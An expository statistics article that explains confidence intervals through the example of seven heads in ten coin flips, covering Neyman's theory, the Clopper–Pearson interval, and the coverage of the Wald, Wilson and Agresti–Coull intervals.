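# Confidence intervals: what they say about an unknown parameter, worked through with a few flips of a coin

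## The coin, the unknown chance of heads and two meanings of probability

A confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown quantity, calculated from data. The rule for calculating it gives a range that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated uses, usually 95 per cent. The "margin of error" in an opinion poll is normally half the width of a confidence interval. Jerzy Neyman, a statistician at University College London, set out the theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). Many scientific journals now require authors to report confidence intervals, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues noted in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016), a guide to how people misread them.

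Most of the difficulties with confidence intervals arise even with very little data. Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and gets seven heads. She can hardly say that the coin is biased, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten flips a little more than one time in six. She can hardly say that it is fair either, because many biased coins could have given the same result.

The *parameter* is the fixed, unknown number she wants to know, here the coin's chance of landing heads, written θ (the Greek letter theta). Her ten flips are the *sample*. An *estimate* is a number she calculates from the sample to stand in for the parameter. The obvious estimate is the share of heads, k/n, where k is the number of heads and n the number of flips, which here is 0.7. Neyman described an estimate as a result that "presumably" does not differ much from the true value, and then asked what exactly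 "presumably" means. He saw no way to make the word precise except through probability. Using probability requires a model that assigns a probability to every possible result of the ten flips.

### The binomial model

The usual model for coin flips is the binomial. It rests on two assumptions: θ stays the same from one flip to the next, and the flips are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chances on another. The flipper also settles the number of flips, n, in advance. Any particular sequence of seven heads and three tails then has probability θ^7 (1−θ)^3, whatever the order, and there are 120 such orders. In general, writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to place k heads among n flips,

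P(k) = C(n,k) θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k).

For a fair coin, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips are equally probable, and 120 of them have exactly seven heads, so the probability of seven heads is 120/1024, or 0.117. For a coin with θ = 0.7, the formula gives 120 × 0.7^7 × 0.3^3, or 0.267.

| Heads in ten flips | Probability if θ = 0.5 | Probability if θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
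| 1 | 0.010 | under 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.103 |
| 6 | 0.205 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.267 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.233 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

Each column of the table fixes θ and varies the number of heads, but we can also fix the number of heads at seven and vary θ. The formula gives 0.009 at θ = 0.3, 0.117 at 0.5, 0.215 at 0.6, 0.267 at 0.7, 0.201 at 0.8 and 0.057 at 0.9. Statisticians call this function of θ the *likelihood*. It peaks at k/n, so 0.7 is also called the maximum likelihood estimate.

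The term "likelihood" is easy to misread, because in ordinary English it means probability. The figure 0.267 is the probability of seven heads if θ is 0.7, not the probability that θ is 0.7. The likelihood curve is not a probability distribution for θ, because the area under it from θ = 0 to θ = 1 is 1/11 rather than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) also warns that the maximum likelihood estimate is the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, which need not be the hypothesis that is most probable given the data.

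### How much the share of heads varies

Suppose she flips the same coin another ten times, and then another ten. The share of heads will vary from one set to the next. Its possible values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and these values together with their probabilities make up its *sampling distribution*. Lane, in *Sampling Distribution of p*, gives the example of an election in which 60 per cent of voters prefer one candidate and a pollster asks ten voters at random. Six supporters is the most probable result, but the binomial formula gives it a probability of only 0.25. Seven supporters has a probability of 0.21, so a share of 0.7 in the sample would not be unusual.

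The sampling distribution has its centre at θ. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between the share of heads and θ, is the *standard error*. A single flip, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has variance θ(1−θ). The variances of independent flips add up, so the number of heads has variance nθ(1−θ), and dividing that number by n to get a share divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives

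standard error = √(θ(1−θ)/n).

At θ = 0.7 and n = 10, the standard error is √0.021, or about 0.145. The results within one standard error of 0.7 are six, seven and eight heads, and their total probability, from the last column of the table, is 0.70. Because n is under the square root, reducing the standard error to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many flips. The standard error also depends on θ, which is unknown. For ten flips, it is 0.158 if θ is 0.5 and 0.095 if θ is 0.9.

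All of this relies on the two binomial assumptions, which real flips meet only approximately. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 flips from 48 people, who caught the coins in their hands. The share of heads was 0.500, but the share of flips that landed on the side they started from was 0.508. This bias differed between people (one flipper reached 0.601 over 2,800 flips) and shrank with practice. The chance of heads on a given flip therefore depends slightly on who flips the coin, how practised they are and which side faces up at the start.

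The flips are also not independent if each one starts from the side on which the last one landed, as these volunteers' flips did, because one head then makes another slightly more probable. Over ten flips the effect is usually small. If the chance of landing on the starting side is 0.508, the true standard error is between 1 and 2 per cent larger than the formula gives for a fair coin, but for the flipper with a chance of 0.601 it would be about 20 per cent larger.

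θ therefore depends on the coin and how it is flipped. Neyman noted that to get heads in half of all tosses in the long run, an experimenter needs both a well-balanced coin and a suitable way of tossing it. A θ of 0.7 would be odd for an ordinary coin caught in the hand. The physical models that Bartoš and colleagues cite allow a real heads bias only if the coin is bent or spins on the ground, so the coin with seven heads is best pictured as a bent one whose behaviour nobody has studied.

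### Two meanings of probability

The formulas above work the same way whatever "probability" means, but the interpretation of a confidence interval depends on which of two main meanings one chooses.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions. A coin has a 0.7 chance of heads if heads would come up in 70 per cent of flips were someone to go on flipping it in the same way. The long run has to be hypothetical. If θ were the share of heads among the flips actually made, seven heads in ten would make θ equal to 0.7 by definition, leaving nothing to estimate. Every coin flipped an odd number of times would also count as biased, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists among the objections to defining probability by actual frequencies. Nobody ever observes the hypothetical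 run, and even the 10,000 flips made by the mathematician John Kerrich, which gave 5,067 heads, are only a sample.

On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how confident a person is, or how confident she ought to be given her evidence. Philosophers have often used bets to make this precise. Someone believes in heads to degree 0.7 if she thinks 70 pence is a fair price at which to buy or sell a bet that pays one pound on heads and nothing on tails.

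When everybody knows a coin's θ, the two readings normally give the same probability of heads on the next flip. They differ over θ itself. Neyman, who worked with the frequency reading, compared an unknown parameter with the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know that digit, but it was not random, because no experiment could make it come out differently. The probability that it lies between 3 and 6, for example, is therefore either 0 or 1, and the only way to learn which is to find the digit. It is 9, so the probability is 0. A digit that someone draws at random from the expansion of π is different, because repeated draws give different digits, each with a frequency.

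The coin's θ is like the thousandth decimal. Flipping the coin again produces new data but not a new θ, so on the frequency reading there is no spread of probabilities over the values θ might have. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can be 10 per cent confident that an unknown digit is a 9. In the same way, she can spread her confidence over the possible values of θ, for example by putting more of it near 0.5 than near 0.9.

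Neyman thought other readings of probability besides his own were legitimate. He said the rival theories were like Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, each internally consistent, and that choosing between them was a matter of taste and convenience. Switching between them halfway through an argument causes trouble. According to Greenland and colleagues, many scientists with statistical training still do this when they calculate how often data of some kind would occur under a hypothesis and then treat the answer as the probability of the hypothesis.

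### A test, a p-value and Bayes' theorem

In a significance test, a researcher picks one value of the parameter, often called the null hypothesis, and decides beforehand which results would be improbable enough under that value to reject it. For a fair coin flipped ten times and a limit of 5 per cent, those results are 0, 1, 9 and 10 heads, with a total probability of 0.021. Adding 2 and 8 heads would raise the total to 0.109, which is over the limit. Seven heads is not one of the results that lead to rejection, so the test does not reject fairness.

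A p-value expresses a test's result as a number from 0 to 1 rather than as a decision to reject or not reject the hypothesis. It is the probability, assuming the hypothesis and the rest of the model, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar for the American Statistical Association, gives roughly this definition. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips, the results at least as extreme under the hypothesis that it is fair are 7 to 10 heads and 0 to 3 heads, so the two-sided p-value is 352/1024, or 0.344.

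This does not mean that the coin has a 34 per cent probability of being fair. The calculation assumes a fair coin, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. A p-value this large is not evidence for fairness either. Greenland and colleagues point out that whenever a p-value is below 1, some other hypothesis is more compatible with the data. Here that hypothesis is θ = 0.7, which has a p-value of 1. Small p-values also need careful interpretation, because a p-value depends on every assumption in the model. A run of nine heads might come from a biased coin or from flips that were not independent.

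Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising degrees of belief when data come in. We multiply the prior probability of each value of θ by the likelihood of that value, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone is sure that θ is either 0.5 or 0.7 and thinks the two equally probable. Seven heads is about 2.3 times as probable if θ is 0.7 as if it is 0.5 (0.267 against 0.117), so she should now give a probability of 0.69 to θ = 0.7 and 0.31 to θ = 0.5.

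Both camps accept the theorem. Neyman called the solution theoretically perfect for cases in which the parameter is itself random, as θ would be if someone had drawn the coin from a bag of bent coins in known proportions. But he objected that such cases are rare. Parameters are generally unknown constants, and even when they vary at random, the statistician usually doesn't know how often each value occurs.

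### Why one number is not enough

The flipper can conclude little about θ from the estimate of 0.7 or the p-value of 0.344. The p-value concerns only the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so it leaves open how she should regard other values of θ, such as 0.4 or 0.8. The estimate is a better start, but Neyman thought it obviously impossible to assume that an estimate exactly equals the parameter, and 0.7 alone doesn't show how far off it might be. She would have reported the same 0.7 after 700 heads in 1,000 flips, where the standard error is about 0.0145 instead of 0.145.

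In the 1930s, Neyman looked through recent publications and found that almost everyone who printed an estimate added a standard error after a plus-or-minus sign. He took this to show that they were really thinking of two numbers, a lower and an upper limit, with the true value presumably between them.

For the coin, 0.7 plus or minus one standard error gives a range of 0.555 to 0.845, which excludes 0.5, the value for a fair coin. Two standard errors give 0.41 to 0.99, which includes it. We have no reason yet to prefer one multiple to the other, and the standard error of 0.145 is itself an estimate, because we used 0.7 in place of the unknown θ in the formula. To choose between the ranges in a principled way, we need to know how often each rule produces a range that contains the true value.

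## How a confidence interval is built

Neyman first chose how often the range should contain θ and then looked for rules that achieve this, rather than starting from a formula such as "the share of heads plus or minus two standard errors".

### Neyman's definition

The flipper needs a lower limit L and an upper limit U for every result she might get. With ten flips this means eleven pairs of limits, one for each number of heads from 0 to 10, and she has to settle all of them before the first flip. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman called L and U confidence limits if

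P(L ≤ θ ≤ U) = 0.95, whatever the value of θ.

The statistician may replace 0.95 with any other level. In this formula θ is a constant, but L and U vary because they depend on the number of heads. To check a rule, we assume a value of θ, find which of the eleven results give an interval containing that value, and add up their binomial probabilities. The sum is the rule's *coverage* at that θ. A rule with the required coverage at every θ is a *confidence procedure*, and that required coverage is its *confidence level*.

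The condition "whatever the value of θ" is the hard one to meet. Someone who ignores the coin and always reports 0.4 to 0.6 is right every time if θ is 0.5 and never right if θ is 0.7. Since she doesn't know θ, she doesn't know how often her rule works. With a confidence procedure, she can know how often it works without knowing θ.

Neyman recommended that practical statisticians observe the data, calculate the two limits, and state that θ lies between them. These steps form a random experiment that produces a true statement with probability 0.95. Someone who always follows them will therefore be right in about 95 per cent of cases in the long run. Neyman applied the 95 per cent to the steps and refused to treat it as the probability that θ lies between limits already calculated.

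Neyman compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance in which gamblers may bet on whatever they like, but every bet has the same chance of winning. The organiser knows roughly how often the bank will win without knowing the bets. The value of the unknown parameter θ is like the gambler's choice, which the bank cannot control.

If a statistician works on many different problems, with different parameters and models, the share of true statements will still approach the confidence level, as long as every interval has the same level. Neyman suggested an exercise to show this. In each of 400 problems, the reader draws two numbers at random between 0 and θ, calls the larger one M, and states that θ lies between M and 2M. θ is never below M, and it is above 2M only if both draws fall in the lower half of the range, which has probability 1/4. The coverage is therefore 75 per cent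 for every θ. Neyman set θ to 1 in 155 of the problems, 2 in 37, 10 in 8, 20 in 10 and 30 in 190, and said that any other mixture would work equally well. He would have been extremely surprised if the share of true statements had fallen outside 0.69 to 0.81.

### Acceptance regions

The range from M to 2M is easy to check once you have it, but the definition does not help you find such a rule. Neyman had already described a general way to find one in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). His method starts from the candidate values of θ.

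For each candidate value, we choose an *acceptance region*, a set of results that would together have a probability of at least 95 per cent if that value were true. For a fair coin and ten flips, the region can be 2 to 8 heads, which has a probability of 1002/1024, or 97.9 per cent. Leaving out 8 as well would reduce the probability to 93.5 per cent, below the required 95. Because the number of heads is always a whole number, a region can rarely have a probability of exactly 95 per cent, and for data of this kind Neyman required only 95 per cent or more.

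Usually several regions would qualify, so we need a convention for choosing one. In the table below, we leave out the highest numbers of heads as long as their total probability is no more than 2.5 per cent, and separately do the same with the lowest.

| Candidate θ | Acceptance region (heads in ten flips) | Probability of the region | Does it include 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 3 | 0.987 | no |
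| 0.2 | 0 to 5 | 0.994 | no |
| 0.3 | 0 to 6 | 0.989 | no |
| 0.4 | 1 to 7 | 0.982 | yes |
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 | 0.979 | yes |
| 0.6 | 3 to 9 | 0.982 | yes |
| 0.7 | 4 to 10 | 0.989 | yes |
| 0.8 | 5 to 10 | 0.994 | yes |
| 0.9 | 7 to 10 | 0.987 | yes |

The flipper makes this table before she flips. When she gets seven heads, she keeps every candidate whose region includes 7, which are 0.4 to 0.9, and drops 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A finer list of candidates would give more precise limits.

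The proof that this works is short. Suppose the true value is θ₀, with acceptance region A(θ₀), and the flipper gets k heads. She keeps θ₀ if k is in A(θ₀) and drops it otherwise. "The kept set contains θ₀" and "k is in A(θ₀)" are therefore two descriptions of the same event, so

P(the kept set contains θ₀) = P(k is in A(θ₀)) ≥ 0.95.

The argument doesn't depend on the actual value of θ₀, so it holds for every coin, and she doesn't need to know which row of the table describes hers. If θ is 0.6, for example, she keeps 0.6 whenever she gets from 3 to 9 heads, which happens 98.2 per cent of the time. If θ is 0.2, she keeps 0.2 whenever she gets 5 heads or fewer, which happens 99.4 per cent of the time.

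Neyman drew the construction as a diagram, with the possible results along the horizontal axis and θ on the vertical axis. Each acceptance region is a horizontal line, and together the lines form a band he called the confidence belt. The statistician draws the belt line by line before seeing any data. Once she has her result, she follows the vertical line at that point and reads off the values of θ where it enters and leaves the belt.

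Every possible result must belong to at least one region, or the flipper could end up with no interval, and the values she keeps must not have gaps between them. In the problem with two random draws, Neyman gave an example of regions that fail. Suppose the region for each θ consists of the pairs in which both draws are more than 13.4 per cent of θ. Its probability is 0.866², or 75 per cent, as required. But the pair 0.1 and 1.9 belongs to no region, because θ must be at least 1.9, so 0.1 is at most about 5 per cent of θ. The regions for the coin don't have this problem. Their two ends never move down as θ rises, so the values kept for any result form an unbroken range.

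### The limits for seven heads, and for every other result

For low values of θ, seven heads is too many. The probability of seven or more heads is 0.011 if θ is 0.3 and 0.026 if θ is 0.35. Somewhere between the two it passes 0.025, and from there on 7 belongs to the acceptance region. The lower limit is thus the solution of P(7 or more heads) = 0.025, or in full

120 L^7 (1−L)^3 + 45 L^8 (1−L)^2 + 10 L^9 (1−L) + L^10 = 0.025,

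which gives L = 0.348. For high values of θ, seven heads is too few. The probability of seven or fewer is 0.070 if θ is 0.9 and 0.012 if θ is 0.95, and it equals 0.025 at U = 0.933. The 95 per cent interval for seven heads in ten flips is therefore [0.348, 0.933].

These equations can be solved without trial and error by using the beta distribution, a standard distribution on the range from 0 to 1 that spreadsheets and statistics programs include. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters* (Scholz, 2007) shows that the binomial sums equal values of this distribution. The lower limit is the point with 2.5 per cent of the probability below it in the beta distribution with parameters k and n−k+1, here 7 and 4. The upper limit is the point with 97.5 per cent below it when the parameters are k+1 and n−k, here 8 and 3.

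With no heads, the lower limit is 0, because "0 or more heads" is certain for every coin and so no value of θ is too low to be consistent with the result. With ten heads, the upper limit is 1, because "10 or fewer heads" is also certain for every coin. In both cases, the equation for the other limit can be solved by hand. For ten heads it is L^10 = 0.025, so L is the tenth root of 0.025, or 0.692.

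Clopper and Pearson (1934) published these limits for binomial data in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, and statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson interval. For ten flips, the whole procedure fits in a small table.

| Heads in ten flips | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.445 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.738 |
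| 5 | 0.187 | 0.813 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.878 |
| 7 | 0.348 | 0.933 |
| 8 | 0.444 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.555 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.692 | 1 |

The table is symmetrical because swapping heads and tails turns θ into 1−θ. Park and Leemis give limits of 0.0667 and 0.652 for three successes in ten trials, which are the limits for seven heads subtracted from 1. A single interval is usually not symmetrical about its estimate. For seven heads, the lower limit is 0.352 below 0.7 and the upper limit is only 0.233 above it, whereas an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate is always symmetrical.

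We can also check the coverage from this table. If θ is 0.7, the intervals for 4 to 10 heads contain it. These counts form the acceptance region for 0.7 in the earlier table, and the probability of getting one of them is 0.989.

### A single flip

We can follow the same construction in full for one flip. If θ is below 0.025, heads has a probability below 2.5 per cent, so the acceptance region contains only tails. If θ is above 0.975, the region contains only heads. For every θ in between, it contains both.

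If the coin lands heads, the flipper drops the values below 0.025, so her interval is [0.025, 1]. If it lands tails, her interval is [0, 0.975].

This is a valid 95 per cent procedure because its coverage is at least 97.5 per cent for every coin. If θ = 0.5, both intervals contain θ, so she is always right. If θ = 0.01, she is wrong only when the coin lands heads, so she is right 99 per cent of the time. Yet after seeing heads, she has ruled out only the coins that land heads less than once in 40 flips on average.

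She could narrow the intervals slightly, to [0.05, 1] for heads and [0, 0.95] for tails. The coverage would still be at least 95 per cent for every θ, because no value of θ lies outside both intervals. The Clopper–Pearson rule allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end of the distribution, even when an error is possible at only one end. But no convention would help much, because one flip gives very little information about θ. The confidence level describes how often the interval contains θ, and a procedure can achieve it by giving very wide intervals.

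### Intervals and tests

An acceptance region for one value of θ defines a significance test of that value: the value is rejected if the result falls outside the region. The confidence interval is therefore the set of values that the observed result does not reject. With a 5 per cent limit, the test of fairness (θ = 0.5) rejects at 0, 1, 9 and 10 heads, which are the only results whose intervals in the table leave out 0.5.

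From [0.348, 0.933], the flipper can read off the verdict on every possible θ. The data do not lead her to reject 0.4, 0.5 or 0.8, but they do lead her to reject 0.3 and 0.95. (Strictly, the test also rejects the two limits themselves, as Scholz notes, but including them makes no practical difference.)

The match holds only between an interval and the test that produced it. Suppose the coin lands heads in none of the ten flips. If θ = 0.3, the probability of no heads is 0.028. This is above 2.5 per cent, so the test behind the Clopper–Pearson interval does not reject 0.3, and the interval, [0, 0.308], includes it. Another common two-sided test adds up the probabilities of all the results that are no more probable than the one observed. At θ = 0.3 these results are 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10 heads, and their total probability is 0.039, which is below 5 per cent, so this test rejects 0.3. Both tests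 keep their error rate to 5 per cent or less, but someone who reports an interval from one and a p-value from the other may seem to contradict herself.

For the mean of a set of measurements, the same reasoning gives the familiar "plus or minus" form. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, use an example with 50 observations, a mean of 101.71 and a standard deviation of 9.07, which gives a standard error of 1.28. The usual test rejects any hypothetical mean more than 2.01 standard errors from the observed one, so the values it does not reject run from about 99.1 to 104.3. The confidence level and the sample size determine the multiple of 2.01. The coin has no equally simple exact formula, because its standard error changes with θ.

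Many procedures can share a confidence level, and among them Neyman preferred those whose intervals contain false values as rarely as possible. By the argument used in the proof above, the probability that an interval contains a false value is the probability that the matching test fails to reject it. Finding the best interval therefore means finding the most powerful test, a problem Neyman had already worked on with Egon Pearson. In the problem with two random draws, the interval from M to 2M is the best possible in this sense. Another rule with the same 75 per cent coverage uses the interval from 4/3 of the average of the draws to 4 times the average, which is always at least a third longer. But Neyman proved that for most of the models statisticians use, no procedure is best against all false values.

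### One-sided limits

A best procedure exists more often when only one limit matters. Neyman's examples were a seed merchant who wants to guarantee that at least a certain share of seeds will germinate, and a buyer of manufactured goods who wants to know the largest share that might be defective. The statistician can then put the whole 5 per cent allowed for error at one end. An interval with 2.5 per cent at each end is called *central*.

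For seven heads in ten, solving P(7 or more heads) = 0.05 gives a one-sided interval of [0.393, 1]. Its lower limit is higher than the central interval's 0.348, but it tells the flipper nothing about how large θ might be. The interval even includes θ = 1, although a coin with θ = 1 could never have produced three tails. The underlying test counts only high numbers of heads as evidence against a value of θ, so it never rejects a value for being too high. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana make the same point with their example of the mean, where the matching one-sided interval runs from 99.6 to infinity and so includes 150. They conclude that we should not read a confidence interval as a range of plausible values. The objection is strongest for one-sided intervals, though a central interval is also just the set of values that a particular test does not reject.

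One-sided limits are most useful for rare events. If an accident never happens in n trials, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit for its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. Engineers call this approximation the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Scholz calculates that a central interval would need 23 per cent more trials to give the same upper limit, and recommends the one-sided limit when small probabilities are the main concern.

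The flipper has to choose between the two kinds of interval before she sees the data. Suppose she plans to use a central interval but switches to a one-sided one if all ten flips come out the same, because only one limit is then in question. For ten heads, this changes her interval from [0.692, 1] to [0.741, 1]. If the coin has θ = 0.74, her interval misses θ when she gets ten heads (probability 0.049) or four or fewer (probability 0.024), so her coverage is 92.7 per cent instead of at least 95. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, had a special case in its algorithm from 2004 that reduced coverage below 95 per cent for some values of the parameter. Its author removed it in 2007 and now tells users to choose between one-sided and two-sided intervals beforehand.

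### How the method came about

Neyman had some of these results by about 1930 and taught them in Warsaw before he moved to London. The term "confidence interval" appeared in a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in June 1934. The paper was mainly about how to draw samples from a population, and most of the theory of intervals was in an appendix. Neyman credited the statistician R. A. Fisher with discovering that one could estimate a parameter without assuming prior probabilities. Fisher called his own limits "fiducial", but Neyman chose a new word because he thought Fisher's related idea of "fiducial probability" had caused misunderstandings. Neyman described the solution as "not less than a revolution in the theory of statistics".

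Clopper and Pearson's paper included charts from which a researcher could read the confidence limits for a proportion or work out how large a sample she would need.

In 1934 Neyman still gave θ a probability distribution, but he assumed the distribution was unknown and proved that it didn't affect the result. By 1937 he regarded the assumption that θ has a distribution as artificial and dropped it. He also extended the theory to models with several unknown parameters. The 1937 version deals with continuous measurements, for which the coverage can equal the chosen level exactly.

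For counts such as the number of heads, the Clopper–Pearson interval is still by far the most widely used "exact" interval, according to Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Exact intervals are calculated from the binomial distribution itself, and their coverage never falls below the stated level, which is why some regulatory authorities insist on them. The coverage of a 95 per cent interval can be higher than 95 per cent, and it was between 97.9 and 99.4 per cent at all nine values of θ in the table of acceptance regions.

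## Why ten flips cannot give exactly 95 per cent coverage

The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage exceeds 95 per cent because ten flips can give only eleven different numbers of heads. For a fair coin, an acceptance region with a probability of exactly 95 per cent would have to contain 972.8 of the 1,024 possible sequences.

All the sequences with the same number of heads enter or leave a region together, which limits the probabilities a region can have. The region from 3 to 7 heads has a probability of 912/1024, or 89.1 per cent. Adding 2 and 8 heads raises it to 97.9 per cent, and no symmetric region lies in between. If the region can be lopsided, the best unbroken one below 95 per cent runs from 0 to 7 heads and has a probability of 94.5 per cent.

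At any other θ, coverage is likewise the sum of the probabilities P(k) of the results whose intervals contain θ. When θ changes slightly, these probabilities change slightly. But when θ crosses a limit of one of the eleven intervals, a whole term enters or leaves the sum, and the coverage jumps by P(k). A graph of coverage against θ therefore has a sawtooth shape. It may pass through 95 per cent at a few values of θ, but it can't stay there. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, coverage never falls below 95 per cent. Several other intervals have coverage below 95 per cent for some coins, but most of them are shorter.

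### The Wald, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals

The best-known alternatives replace the binomial distribution with the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If n is large, the share of heads is approximately normal, with its centre at θ and a standard deviation equal to the standard error. A normal quantity is within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95 per cent of the time. So, in about 95 per cent of samples,

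|k/n − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1−θ)/n).

The flipper knows k and n and wants the values of θ that satisfy this inequality. The difficulty is that θ appears on both sides. The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, avoids the problem by putting k/n in place of θ under the square root. This gives

k/n ± 1.96 √((k/n)(1−k/n)/n).

For seven heads in ten, the estimated standard error is 0.145, so the interval is 0.7 ± 0.284, or [0.416, 0.984].

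Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 leaves θ where it is. Squaring both sides of the inequality turns it into a quadratic in θ, which for seven heads in ten is

1.384 θ² − 1.784 θ + 0.49 ≤ 0.

The two roots are 0.397 and 0.892, so the Wilson interval is [0.397, 0.892]. Writing z for 1.96, the general solution has its centre at (k + z²/2)/(n + z²) and extends on either side by

z/(n + z²) × √(n(k/n)(1−k/n) + z²/4).

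Dalitz (2018), in *Construction of Confidence Intervals*, derives the Wilson interval by putting the normal distribution into the equations for the Clopper–Pearson limits. The Wilson interval approaches the Wald interval as n grows.

Since z² is about 3.84, the centre of the Wilson interval is the share of heads she would have seen with 1.92 extra heads and 1.92 extra tails. For seven heads this moves the centre from 0.7 to 0.644. In 1998 Alan Agresti and Brent Coull rounded the extra flips to two heads and two tails and then applied the Wald formula to the enlarged sample. Seven heads in ten becomes nine in fourteen, and the interval is 0.643 ± 0.251, or [0.392, 0.894]. (Some later papers use the unrounded 1.92, which gives an upper limit of 0.897.)

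| Heads in ten flips | Wald | Wilson | Agresti–Coull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.190 to 0.810 | 0.237 to 0.763 | 0.238 to 0.762 |
| 6 | 0.296 to 0.904 | 0.313 to 0.832 | 0.312 to 0.831 |
| 7 | 0.416 to 0.984 | 0.397 to 0.892 | 0.392 to 0.894 |
| 8 | 0.552 to 1.048 | 0.490 to 0.943 | 0.478 to 0.951 |
| 9 | 0.714 to 1.086 | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.571 to 1.001 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.722 to 1 | 0.674 to 1.040 |

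For fewer than five heads, the limits are 1 minus the limits for the matching number of tails. Some of the Wald and Agresti–Coull limits are above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so in practice people cut them off at 1.

The last row shows a worse fault in the Wald interval. After ten heads, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1. It therefore excludes every coin that can land tails, although a coin with θ = 0.9 gives ten heads 35 per cent of the time, and even a fair coin does so about once in a thousand attempts.

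### Coverage for ten flips

The coverage at θ = 0.5 is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain 0.5. The Wald interval for 8 heads starts at 0.552, so it excludes 0.5, and by symmetry so does the interval for 2 heads. Only the intervals for 3 to 7 heads contain 0.5, which gives a coverage of 89.1 per cent. The Wilson interval for 8 heads starts at 0.490, so the intervals for 2 to 8 heads contain 0.5 and the coverage is 97.9 per cent, the same as for Clopper–Pearson.

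At θ = 0.9, the Wald intervals for 6, 7, 8 and 9 heads contain θ, but the one for 10 heads does not. These four outcomes have probabilities 0.011, 0.057, 0.194 and 0.387, so the coverage is only 65.0 per cent. The Wilson intervals contain 0.9 only for 8, 9 and 10 heads, so their coverage is 93.0 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson intervals also contain it for 7 heads, which raises the coverage to 98.7 per cent.

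| θ | Wald | Wilson | Agresti–Coull | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.6 | 89.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.7 | 84.0% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 65.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.95 | 40.0% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A table with so few rows leaves out most of the jumps. At θ = 0.71 the Wald coverage is 79.4 per cent, and at θ = 0.72 it is 92.8 per cent. The two coins behave almost identically, but the Wald interval for nine heads starts at 0.714, so it contains 0.72 but not 0.71.

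The Wilson interval's coverage also falls below 95 per cent for some values of θ. Its upper limit for nine heads is 0.982, so if θ is 0.983, only the interval for ten heads contains it. Such a coin gives ten heads 84 per cent of the time, so the coverage is 84 per cent.

The Wald interval often misses θ, even though it can be almost as wide as the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. For seven heads, its width is 0.568, against 0.585 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.495 for Wilson. Part of the trouble is its centre. When a coin with a high θ gives even more heads than expected, the Wald interval sits too high and its estimated standard error shrinks.

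### Larger samples do not cure the Wald interval

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the Wald interval's exact coverage for many combinations of n and θ and found that the usual textbook warnings, about small samples or values of θ near 0 or 1, are far too mild. For a fair coin, the coverage is 95.1 per cent with 17 flips, 90.4 per cent with 18 and 91.9 per cent with 40. With 100 flips, it is 95.2 per cent if θ is 0.106 and 91.1 per cent if θ is 0.107.

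One of their examples has θ = 0.005, a plausible rate for defective items in a factory. As n grows, the coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 per cent at n = 591, then drops to 79.2 per cent at n = 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one defective item, for which the upper Wald limit is about 2.958/n. This limit is just above 0.005 at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592, where the interval no longer contains θ. Such samples have a probability of 15.3 per cent, so the coverage falls by that amount. It recovers to 94.8 per cent at n = 953, then drops to 85.2 per cent at n = 954.

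Brown and colleagues also collected the conditions under which eleven popular textbooks allowed the Wald interval. A common condition was that nθ and n(1−θ) should both be at least 5, or at least 10. Nobody can check this, since θ is unknown, and meeting the condition does not ensure coverage close to 95 per cent. A fair coin flipped 40 times meets it easily, but coverage is only 91.9 per cent. With the threshold of 5, coverage can be as low as 87.5 per cent even for arbitrarily large n. Replacing θ with the observed share makes the condition checkable, but coverage is an average over all the results that might occur, so a condition on the one result that did occur cannot guarantee it.

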